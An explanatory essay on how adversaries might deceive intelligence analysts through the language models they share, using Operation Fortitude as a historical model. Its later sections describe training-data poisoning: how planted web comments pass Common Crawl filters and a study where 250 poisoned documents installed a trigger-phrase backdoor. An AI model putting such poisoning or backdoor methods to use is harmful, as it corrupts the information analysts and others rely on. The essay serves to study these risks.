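# Deception campaigns against the AI models that intelligence analysts share

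## How do intelligence analysts use language models, and how many share one?

Intelligence professionals use the term "denial and deception" for hiding true evidence from an opponent's intelligence service and supplying that service with false evidence. States have done both for centuries. In 1944, for example, the Allies' Operation Fortitude persuaded German intelligence that the main landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy. For most of that history, deceivers had to fool people, often one suspicious analyst at a time. Many analysts now search, summarise and draft with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they rely on the same few suppliers. A falsehood that gets past one model might therefore reach many assessments at once and mislead a whole community of analysts, though nobody has publicly documented a case.

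The worry about these campaigns rests on the premise that many analysts depend on the same model. Published user numbers, which run into the millions, don't establish this, because most of those users are probably not analysts.

### From reports to a judgment

Intelligence agencies generally separate the people who collect information from the people who analyze it. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works from imagery, and several agencies track threats with physical sensors, as Bajak recounts in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). The CIA recruits human agents abroad. These are all channels, meaning ways for evidence to reach an intelligence service. Ordinary web pages are another. An all-source analyst combines evidence from several channels to answer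 questions that no single report settles.

In an invented case, a minister wants to know whether a hostile neighbour is about to attack. An agent reports that the neighbour's army has cancelled leave. An intercepted message mentions extra fuel. A satellite image shows tents near the border, and a provincial news site describes a routine autumn exercise. For each item, the analyst asks who produced it, whether that person was in a position to know, and whether two reports that seem to confirm each other come from the same original source. The analyst then compares the rival explanations (an attack, an exercise, a bluff) and looks for evidence that fits one and counts against the others. Finally, the analyst writes an assessment, usually with a few sentences of "key judgments" at the top because busy readers may read only those. Colleagues review the draft before it goes out.

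A key judgment can carry both a probability and a confidence level, which outsiders tend to confuse. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US agencies, ties words to ranges of probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Confidence, which analysts state as high, moderate or low, reflects the basis for the estimate, including how much source material there is and how good it is. An analyst can think an attack unlikely but hold that view with low confidence because it depends on a single human source. A deceiver can try to influence both ratings. One convincing lie can change the probability, and sending the same lie through three channels can also raise the confidence.

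Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compared analysts' work to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing the pieces (denial) while "placing pieces of an entirely different puzzle" on the pile (deception). Brown thought agencies would invite disaster if they adopted generative AI too quickly or too completely.

### Where outside text gets into a model

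A language model is a program that takes some text and computes, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the probability that it comes next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has built a whole answer. The probabilities depend on billions of stored numbers, called parameters. To set them, a developer runs the program on an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and other sources, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Further training, on example conversations and on ratings of answers, turns the model into an assistant. The developer then freezes the parameters and releases the model. After that, an answer depends on the frozen parameters and on the text that the user, or the software around the model, supplies.

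Outside text can enter at three places, one of which is the training data. An adversary can change a model's later behaviour by getting material into the text it learns from, which is called training-data poisoning. Any effect is stored in the model's parameters, so every copy of the model has it, including a copy on a sealed government network. It may also be hard to remove. John Beieler, then the AI lead at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak in 2024 that nobody could guarantee that a language model had been made to forget one piece of information. He was referring to private citizens' personal data, but the same difficulty would presumably apply to a planted falsehood.

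Deceivers can also reach a model through open sources retrieved for it. When a user asks a question, retrieval software fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A page published in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon, but its reach is narrower than that of training data, because it affects only users whose questions bring it up. Some tools draw on a wide range of sources. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor to US agencies, told Bajak that its system drew on more than 5,000 open-source data streams in 250 languages.

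The remaining entry point is the agency's own files. The same kind of software can search agents' reports, intercepts and earlier assessments instead of the web. Old methods of deception still work here. An adversary can plant a false report in the files without access to the agency's computers, by feeding it to an agent whose handler then files it.

Cutting a tool off from the internet closes only one of these routes. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article on the Pentagon's AI tools, describes CamoGPT, an Army system that cannot reach the web but can process classified information on the military's Secret-level network. An adversary can't feed CamoGPT a new web page directly, but could still influence it through the text its underlying model learned from or the documents its users give it, which a foreign service would want to tamper with.

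### What the intelligence agencies have built

American agencies were using generative AI three years before ChatGPT came out. In a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, Rhombus Power analysed unclassified data on the trade in illicit Chinese fentanyl for the Defense Intelligence Agency, and used generative AI to write evidence summaries for potential criminal cases. Bajak reports that, compared with human analysts working alone, the firm found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce. The CIA was already using older kinds of software to translate text and to alert analysts outside working hours to developments they should come in and look at.

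The closest thing to a public count of analysts using one tool is for Osiris, a generative AI system that the CIA developed. Thousands of analysts across all 18 US intelligence agencies were using it in May 2024, according to Bajak. Osiris works on open-source material, meaning unclassified data that is publicly or commercially available. It writes annotated summaries and has a chatbot for follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that Osiris ran on several models from various commercial providers, but would not name them. Mulchandani also declined to say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks, and said that analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". This requires provenance, a record of where a piece of information began and whose hands it passed through.

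Osiris partly supports the premise that analysts share a model. Thousands of them shared the tool in 2024, and it was the kind that planted web pages could reach. But they did not all share one model, at least not for every task, and there is no public account of how the CIA divided the work between models. The user figure is also two and a half years old.

The CIA has since moved toward using AI in analytic judgment itself. In a speech on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software over the coming years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that these assistants are meant to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against tradecraft standards, and sort incoming material to flag trends for a human to review. The CIA ran over 300 AI projects in 2025 and produced its first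 AI-generated intelligence report that year. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Ellis insisted that the AI coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking, but that may be hard to ensure. Most readers rely on an assessment's key judgments, and drafting a sentence about likelihood involves an initial choice about what the evidence means, even if an analyst later changes every word. Analysts also cannot weigh a report that the software ranked too low to show them. These are still plans, and Ellis did not say how many analysts have such an assistant today or which model it runs on, though the CIA does want several vendors.

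The NSA also wants AI to help its analysts search very large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that his agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to adopting AI because none exists (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

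### GenAI.mil and its two million users

The largest user counts come from the Pentagon. GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI tools, opened in December 2025 with an email inviting the whole workforce to try a special version of Google's Gemini (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). By late September an official claimed it had drawn more than two million in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

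All of these people had only one model family to choose from on the portal, Gemini, until OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. So for almost nine months GenAI.mil was a nearly pure case of a shared model, with well over a million people sending their questions to Gemini.

Very few of the portal's users can have been writing intelligence assessments. It is open to the department's entire workforce of about three million service members and civilians. It handles information up to Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for data that is sensitive but unclassified, while analysts do much of their work on classified networks. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with how the military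 uses OpenAI's products, who said that most military work is unclassified and consists of routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon has published no breakdown of users by job, but it is safe to infer that most are not analysts.

Logging in is also a weak sign of dependence. In May 2026 the Pentagon reported over 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Even at just under 100 million prompts, the average user sent fewer than four a week, though that average hides heavy users. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who described an order that subordinates run every product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. An analytic team under that rule would send every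 draft through one of three commercial models. Another official said in the same article that a job that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model.

### The models on classified networks

Classified networks matter more for intelligence work, and for a time they came much closer to relying on a single model. Of the four companies that the Pentagon first picked for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic also had its models in classified work, through a partnership with the data-analysis firm Palantir, DefenseScoop reports. This work ran mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Defense Department used Claude in Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for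 research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Vincent reports.

Michael's admission is the strongest public evidence for the premise because it comes from the official responsible and concerns classified systems used for intelligence analysis. But Michael was defending a decision to drop a supplier that the department was facing in court, and had reason to make the old arrangement sound bad. The remark is about the Pentagon, so it does not establish what the CIA was using. Michael also did not say how many analysts worked with Claude or how often its summaries appeared in finished assessments.

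The arrangement ended in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally given to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems.

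The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk rests on two laws, and the courts have split. In late August a federal district judge in California found the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in the other case by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeals ruling still stood as of that article, dated 20 November.

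The Pentagon has replaced Claude. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers information up to secret, and DefenseScoop describes Level 7 as the tier for top-secret data. Michael counted Microsoft and Amazon as suppliers of infrastructure, so the eight agreements do not mean eight models. At the time of the announcement, it was unclear which of the companies already had permission to operate on those networks.

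The evidence is firmer for a few of them. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, including one that reflects OpenAI's deployment on a classified network. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September, and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier. Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok, and Michael said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether. 정 (2026) notes in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the move had overrun its deadline because Claude was in so many systems.

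The overrun gives some idea of how deep the dependence was. Changing models also has a less visible drawback. Each model fails in its own way, as Scientific American observed of the switch, so analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong have to start again with its successors. For a while, at least, they will be less able to notice when an answer is odd.

Far less is public about other countries. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering and processing intelligence. The evidence was a research paper that does not establish whether any Chinese analyst uses the tool. An intelligence service that builds on a freely available model starts with the same parameters as everyone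 else who downloaded it, including its opponents.

### Sharing an interface, a model or a set of files

Analysts can share a tool in three ways, and each exposes them to a different kind of deception. They share an interface when they type into the same program, a model when the same parameters produce their answers, and files when those answers draw on the same documents.

Analysts who share an interface may not share a model. GenAI.mil now offers three suppliers' models through one interface, and a single person may move between them. A defense official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working on text. The reverse also happens, or easily could. An analyst in Maven and an analyst at another agency may use different interfaces but send their questions to the same OpenAI model. Two analysts with different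 models may also be searching the same archive.

Analysts may share a model, an archive or search software, and which of these matters depends on where the falsehood entered. Poisoned training data would affect everyone who uses that model, through any program, but not users of an unrelated model unless its developer trained it on the same text. A false report in a common archive can reach everyone who searches the archive, even if they can choose among three models. Planted web pages fall between these cases because the search software attached to the interface usually determines which pages any model receives. In 2024, Osiris used several models to process open-source material for thousands of people, which gave them some protection against a fault in one model but much less against a fault in the material.

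No public figure shows how many analysts depend on one model. Calculating one would require knowing how many all-source analysts use each model, for which tasks, and how often the model's wording or choice of documents survives into a finished assessment. Agencies may hold such records, but they have released only counts of users, and for Osiris only the word "thousands". The public evidence shows that large numbers of American analysts have shared a tool and that the Pentagon's classified work ran for a time on one company's model, but it doesn't establish that analysts broadly depend on one model.

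A foreign service planning a deception would want to know which models to study, though it would not need to know exactly how many analysts share each one. The CIA did not name the models behind Osiris, but the Pentagon announces its suppliers in press releases.

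## How did Operation Fortitude deceive German intelligence?

The planners of Operation Fortitude could send Germany a false report and then track how far up the German chain of command it travelled. By 1944 British officers controlled the spies that Germany believed it had in Britain, and British codebreakers were reading many of the messages in which German officers passed on those spies' reports.

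The Allied planners did not try to hide that an invasion was coming. As HistoryNet points out, everyone knew that the Allies would land in France in the late spring of 1944, but not exactly where or when. *What's the context?* (2014), a post by British government historians, says the aim was to get the enemy to station troops where they would interfere least with Overlord, the invasion of Normandy, and Anvil, a landing in southern France. The planners also wanted to mislead the Germans about the strength, timing and objectives of both.

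### The false threats to Norway and the Pas-de-Calais

Fortitude North feigned a threat to invade Norway, to keep the German garrison there from moving to France. Osprey Publishing's *Allied Deception Prior to D-Day* puts that garrison at some 400,000 troops. The planners invented a British Fourth Army in Scotland, and signallers there sent the radio traffic that such an army would produce. British officials also held talks in Stockholm to suggest that the Allies wanted Sweden's help with an invasion of Norway, though the Swedish government never seems to have been fully convinced.

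Fortitude South simulated a threat to the Pas-de-Calais, the stretch of French coast closest to England. This required the appearance of a large army in south-east England, so the planners revived the First United States Army Group on paper. It had begun in 1943 as a real headquarters staff that planned the invasion, but had since fallen into disuse. The planners gave the command to George Patton, an American general well known to the Germans. They assigned it both invented units and real ones that would later fight in Normandy.

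The story had two stages. Before the landing, the Allies wanted the Germans to believe that the main attack would come at the Pas-de-Calais. Once Allied troops were ashore in Normandy, the agents would call that landing a diversion, intended to draw German reserves away before Patton crossed. The second stage was probably worth more to the Allies, because a lie about where the first landing would happen could last only until 6 June, but the Germans could go on expecting a second landing for weeks.

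The Allies sent much of the false evidence by radio. Even when listeners cannot read a message, they can locate the transmitter with direction-finding equipment and infer from call signs and traffic patterns which headquarters are communicating with each other. Small teams of Allied signallers therefore imitated the radio traffic of whole divisions. The Allies also floated dummy landing craft in the estuaries of south-east England for German aircraft to photograph.

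### The double agents

A double agent pretends to spy for one side while working for the other. Arthur Owens offered his services to MI5, Britain's security service, before the war. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, trusted Owens enough to give him a radio and tell later spies to contact him, and he handed them to MI5. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) counts 21 agents whom the Abwehr sent ahead of Germany's planned invasion of Britain. Twenty of them gave themselves up or were captured by the British, and the other committed suicide.

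The Twenty Committee supervised what the double agents told Germany. Its name came from the Roman numeral XX, which is also a double cross, and the whole arrangement became known as the Double Cross system. The committee's main job was to decide which true facts the agents could give away. A spy who sent only falsehoods would soon lose the Abwehr's trust, so for years the agents mixed false reports with true information that was out of date or did little harm. The British planned to use that trust for one large deception at a critical moment.

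The best known of the agents, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol whom MI5 called Garbo, had started deceiving the Germans on his own. British officials had repeatedly turned him away, so he told the Abwehr that he was in England while he stayed in Lisbon. Over nine months he wrote 39 fictional reports using a map, a guidebook and a few reference works. One described a nonexistent convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta. Decrypted messages showed the German submarine command preparing to intercept it, which helped persuade the British to take Pujol on.

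In London, Garbo's network grew to 27 sub-agents, all imaginary. They gave MI5 a source wherever it needed one. If a report proved false, Garbo could blame a sub-agent, and MI5 could announce the arrest or fatal illness of any sub-agent who became a liability. Roman Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer codenamed Brutus, sent a separate stream of reports. The Germans had captured him and sent him to England as a spy, but he promptly went to MI5.

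### Garbo's message of 9 June 1944

Garbo sent the Germans a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, too late for them to act on it. The warning did the Allies little harm and made Garbo look like a spy who had nearly alerted the Germans in time.

The more important message came three days later. On 8 June, according to Thames & Hudson's *Garbo*, the German High Command authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Pas-de-Calais, to move to Normandy. Garbo advised against the move in the early hours of 9 June. A news story archived by News Sniffer reproduces the version of his message that the Abwehr's Madrid station relayed to Berlin. According to that version, the troops in south-east and eastern England had taken no part in the fighting, the Normandy landings were a "red herring" to tie down German forces, and critical attacks would follow elsewhere,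 quite possibly in the Pas-de-Calais. It also stated that 75 divisions had been in England before the operation began. The report reached Hitler, and the German units halted.

The transmission lasted 122 minutes by one account, which alone should have made the Germans suspicious, but they did not question it. The historian Terry Crowdy, cited in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, notes that British agents in occupied Europe were told to transmit for less than five minutes so that direction finders would not locate them. A real spy in England could hardly have stayed on the air for two hours.

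### Why the reports seemed to confirm each other

Besides its spies, German intelligence had air reconnaissance, radio intercept stations, monitoring of the British press and the BBC, and the interrogation of captured airmen, according to HistoryNet. Even the spies looked like separate sources. Brutus reported to the Abwehr in Paris, a German agent codenamed Tate reported to Hamburg, and Garbo reported to Madrid, as Weapons and Warfare describes. An officer in Berlin who compared their reports saw a Pole, a German and a Spaniard agreeing through three different offices. If the intercept stations then located a headquarters in the same part of England, they seemed to confirm the reports by a different method.

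MI5 controlled all three agents, though, and Allied signallers were following the same story. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with even odds on an attack at the Pas-de-Calais and thinks each report is three times as likely to arrive if the attack is real. Four independent reports would each triple the odds, raising them to 81 to 1. If the same person wrote all four, they should count as one report and raise the odds only to 3 to 1. If that person works for the enemy, the reports should not raise the odds at all. Analysts call it "circular reporting" when one original claim returns by several routes and somebody counts it as several confirmations.

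German intelligence was badly organised to detect the deception. Tavares describes three rival bodies: the Abwehr, the SS security administration that absorbed it in 1944, and Foreign Armies West, the army branch that assessed the Western Allies. Their rivalry often hindered the intelligence effort "to the point of uselessness". Each also had a reason to protect its best sources from its competitors' questions.

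### How Foreign Armies West overcounted the Allies

Foreign Armies West, under Colonel Alexis von Roenne, kept the German tally of Allied divisions, which was far too high. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) lists 38 real Allied divisions for the cross-Channel campaign on 6 June 1944, with seven already ashore in France and 31 yet to cross. Osprey Publishing reports that the Germans also counted more than 40 "ghost" divisions, which would bring their total to about 80. Hitler gave the Japanese ambassador roughly that number in late May. Some historians put the real total nearer 50 because they include units in Britain that were not intended for the invasion. The German figure was about 60 percent too high by that count and about double the real total by Whaley's.

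German officers' estimates of the invasion force ranged from 10 divisions to 70, according to NDU Press (2021). A high count supported the second stage of the Fortitude story, because if the Allies had 75 or 80 divisions and had landed only a few in Normandy, they had plenty left for a bigger attack.

The false agents and radio networks explain most of the inflation, and the usual practice of counting armies made it worse. Analysts have reason to leave doubtful divisions on the list, since removing a real one may make them responsible for a disaster and keeping an imaginary one usually brings no complaint. Von Roenne may also have had his own motives. In one popular account, he let his estimates run high because other German staffs kept cutting them in half. CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* treats his case as self-deception as well as deception. He also secretly opposed Hitler, and the regime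 executed him in October 1944, so some writers suspect that he inflated the numbers on purpose. I would not put much weight on either theory, since the material that reached his office was already false.

A deception can partly fail and still be useful. Fortitude North's main claim, that the Allies would invade Norway, did not convince von Roenne. But according to Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne*, he believed that the Fourth Army existed and was about to move to Kent, where it would have added to the threat to the Pas-de-Calais.

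### How the Allies knew what the Germans believed

Tavares calls Fortitude a "closed loop". The British wrote a false report, which an agent sent to the Abwehr. An Abwehr station enciphered it and radioed it to Berlin, and British codebreakers intercepted and deciphered the message. Intelligence from these decrypts, called "Ultra", let the British compare the message with their original and see whether the Germans had shortened it, doubted it or passed it upward with a recommendation. The British could then drop or revise whatever the Germans did not believe.

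By 1943 the Germans depended almost entirely on double agents for news from the United Kingdom, according to Howard's *Strategic deception in the Second World War*, part of the British official history. Decrypted radio traffic showed the British how far the Germans accepted the false information and acted on it. The questionnaires that the Abwehr sent its agents also indicated what it did not know and what it was planning.

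The Allies even obtained a secondhand account of Hitler's own opinion. Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador, reported the late-May conversation about the 80 divisions to Tokyo, and the Americans decrypted his message. Hitler had told Ōshima to expect diversionary attacks in several places, including Normandy, and then the main attack across the Strait of Dover. The planners could see from this, days before the landing, that they did not need to change their story, though it did not prove that Fortitude had created Hitler's belief.

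### Hiding, showing and the record of past deceptions

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley later argued that all deception combines hiding what is real with showing what is false. A deceiver can hide something by masking it, disguising it as something else, or surrounding it with enough confusing detail that observers cannot pick it out. To show something false, a deceiver can imitate a real thing, invent a new one or use a decoy. In Fortitude, the Allies hid their real preparations while displaying dummy landing craft and an invented army group.

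In "Propositions on Military Deception", Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig classify deceptions by their effect on the target's uncertainty. Some make several options plausible, so that the target delays or spreads its forces thinly. Others make one wrong option so convincing that the target commits to it. The threats to Norway and the Bay of Biscay added to German uncertainty, whereas Fortitude South was meant to convince the Germans of the wrong landing site. Added uncertainty would appear in an intelligence assessment as low confidence, and a successful deception of the second kind as a confident mistake. A deception that fails to produce the confident mistake may still make the target hesitate.

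Whaley's *Stratagem* is the most ambitious attempt to measure whether deception works. It collects every case Whaley knew of from 1914 to 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle. Of the 68 cases, 61 involved surprise and 57 involved deception. The main table, which leaves out one late addition, shows 49 cases with both, 11 with surprise alone and 7 with deception alone. So 49 of the 56 deceptions in that table, or seven in eight, ended in surprise.

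Whaley also compared casualties across a larger set that included smaller battles and operations with neither surprise nor deception. Excluding the most extreme cases, attackers who achieved surprise through deception inflicted an average of 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered. Those who achieved surprise without deception inflicted 2.0, and those who had neither inflicted 1.1.

These figures probably overstate how often deception succeeds. Military histories are less likely to mention a deception that fooled nobody, so Whaley would have missed many failures. His search method also tended to find deception and surprise together. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalls that only six cases had come already labelled as deception, and that he made it a rule to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. Whaley classified the cases himself, and admitted that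 the boundary between strategic and tactical operations was vague.

The statistics in *Stratagem* also cannot show how much the decrypts contributed to deceptions such as Fortitude, because Whaley finished the research shortly before the British and American governments began to open their files on wartime deception. These limitations have less effect on his finding that in every case the victim had received some more or less specific warning. Successful deceptions worked because the victims misread or discounted true evidence they already had.

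### How much did Fortitude change?

The traditional account gives Fortitude much of the credit for the Allied victory. In *Agent GARBO*, MI5 says that it made a "significant contribution" to D-Day through Garbo, although an organisation's account of its own greatest success calls for some caution. In *D-Day Deception* (2009), the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that other factors contributed at least as much, and that the Allies could have succeeded without the deception. She thinks that historians exaggerate Fortitude's effect and so neglect technical and military reasons for the German failure. According to a bookseller's summary, she considers that effect minimal.

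The deployments before June support part of this argument. Feldgrau's *The West on the Eve of D-Day, 1944* recounts that at the end of 1943 Hitler ordered all available forces to assemble behind the Fifteenth Army and the neighbouring wing of the Seventh. Fortitude was not yet under way, so it cannot have caused that decision. There is similar reason to doubt the effect of Fortitude North. Whaley's table lists 16 German divisions in Norway and Denmark in January 1944, 18 on D-Day and 17 at the start of 1945. Because the garrison stayed about the same size during the operation and long after it, Hitler probably would have kept most of those troops there anyway.

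Events in the days after the landing are better evidence that Fortitude mattered. The Germans authorised reinforcements for Normandy on 8 June, then halted them after Garbo's message. Because the troops already had permission to leave, it is hard to argue that they would have stayed where they were anyway. But Garbo's report was one of several signs of a second landing, and nobody can tell how much it contributed to the decision. Allied air attacks on roads and railways would also have delayed the reinforcements.

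Barbier claims that the Allies could have won without Fortitude. This can be true even if Fortitude kept German divisions away from Normandy, because an operation can save many lives without deciding a campaign. The evidence suggests that Fortitude did little to bring German troops to the Pas-de-Calais but helped to keep some of them there at an important moment.

### What a deception needs in order to work

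#### Control of the channels

Deception becomes harder as the target gains more sources that can confirm the real situation. *Deception for the Cyber Defender* describes this problem, which is named after R. V. Jones, the wartime director of British scientific intelligence. The CIA study *Deception Maxims* (1980) adds that more channels can help a deceiver who controls them, because they make the story more convincing. In Fortitude, MI5 controlled the spies, but foreign diplomats in London could still have reported what they saw, so in April 1944 the British government stopped most of them from sending coded telegrams or uncensored mail. No government can close off the open web like that, so anyone who plants material there has to compete with genuine pages or choose a subject that has few of them.

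#### Fit with what the target already believes

It is easier to strengthen an existing belief than to change it, which *Deception Maxims* calls Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general in the American Civil War. A US Army manual hosted by FAS applies the principle to Normandy. Hitler and almost all of his senior advisers already thought that the Pas-de-Calais was the most likely place for an invasion, and the Allies knew this from Ultra. The year before, in 1943, the Allies had staged a threat to the Boulogne area, partly to draw the German air force into battle, but the Germans hardly responded. An invasion of France that year was obviously unlikely, and the deception gave them little reason to think otherwise.

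A falsehood that fits what people already believe is also harder to correct. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who applied psychology to intelligence analysis, described experiments in which people kept an impression after learning that the evidence for it was false. In one, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores unrelated to their performance. Even after the experimenters explained that the scores were fake, participants who had received high scores rated their ability more highly than those who had received low ones. Heuer argued that people interpret evidence by building a causal story around it, and that they keep the story after the evidence is discredited. German intelligence never exposed Brutus, but if it had done so in June 1944, its analysts might have gone on believing in Patton's army group because they had already used it to explain so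 much else.

#### Feedback

Without feedback, a deceiver cannot tell whether the target believes a story, has ignored it, or has seen through it and is pretending to believe it. Fortitude's planners got feedback from decrypted German messages. Few deceivers can expect that kind of access, but someone who targets a commercial language model today may be able to question the same model.

#### A target who can act on the falsehood

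*Double Cross 1944*, Theory and Practice's review of Ben Macintyre's book, reports that one of the people behind the operation said they had to convince only one German, Hitler, who would order the rest to obey. This concentration of authority helped the Allies because a single report that reached Hitler could stop a division.

A target who believes a lie may still not act as the deceiver wants. In early 1941 the British officer Dudley Clarke tried to convince the Italians in East Africa that an attack was coming in British Somaliland, so that they would reinforce it. The Italians believed the story, but they decided that the territory was not worth defending and moved troops toward Eritrea, where the British actually planned to attack. Clarke concluded that a deception plan should begin with what the enemy is supposed to do. Someone planning to deceive analysts would therefore first identify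 which decision a false assessment would change and who would make that decision.

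## Can material planted on the web change what a model learns in training?

Someone who wants to get a falsehood into a large language model's (LLM's) training data has to publish it on the open web and hope that a developer's software collects it, whereas the planners of Fortitude sent their false reports to a spy service that was waiting for them. Publishing false material for people or machines to pick up is known as seeding. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, calls seeding aimed at LLMs "LLM grooming".

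Experiments show that planted text can change what a model learns, and there are signs that state media have already affected the answers of commercial chatbots.

### From a web page to a model's answer

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion items every month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). A developer's software extracts the readable text from each page and removes duplicates. Filters then drop pages that come from blocklisted sites, are in unwanted languages, or score badly for quality, and the model trains on the rest.

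*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much text planted in comments on other people's web pages gets through these steps. The researchers took saved pages from Common Crawl and replaced the comments with their own text, so they did not post anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset.

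Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed every filter. Multiplying the three figures gives an attempt on a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Most pages fail because they have nowhere to comment. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate of 7.2%, so the filters were not detecting the deception.

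Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, presumably because a false claim in ordinary prose looks like any other content. Large companies use their own unpublished crawlers and filters, so their figures could be quite different.

Planted material takes many months to reach analysts through a model. An article published in January 2023 could enter the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, but Meta did not release the model until July 2024. An intelligence agency would then need more time to approve it for classified work.

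### Memorised texts, hidden triggers and false claims

Reports about poisoned models often confuse three effects. A model has memorised a text if it can continue it word for word from the opening. It has a hidden trigger, or backdoor, if a particular string in the prompt sets off behaviour that it otherwise never shows. It asserts a false claim if it gives that claim in answer to ordinary questions that users phrase in their own words. Researchers often call this last effect a belief, as shorthand for answering and reasoning as though the claim were true.

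A deceiver would mainly want the model to assert false claims. Secret triggers would be less useful because analysts do not type them into their questions, and a model that can recite a propaganda article may still say its claims are false when asked.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

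The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it made models of every size write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. That number was enough even for the 13-billion-parameter models, which had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest ones, so the documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

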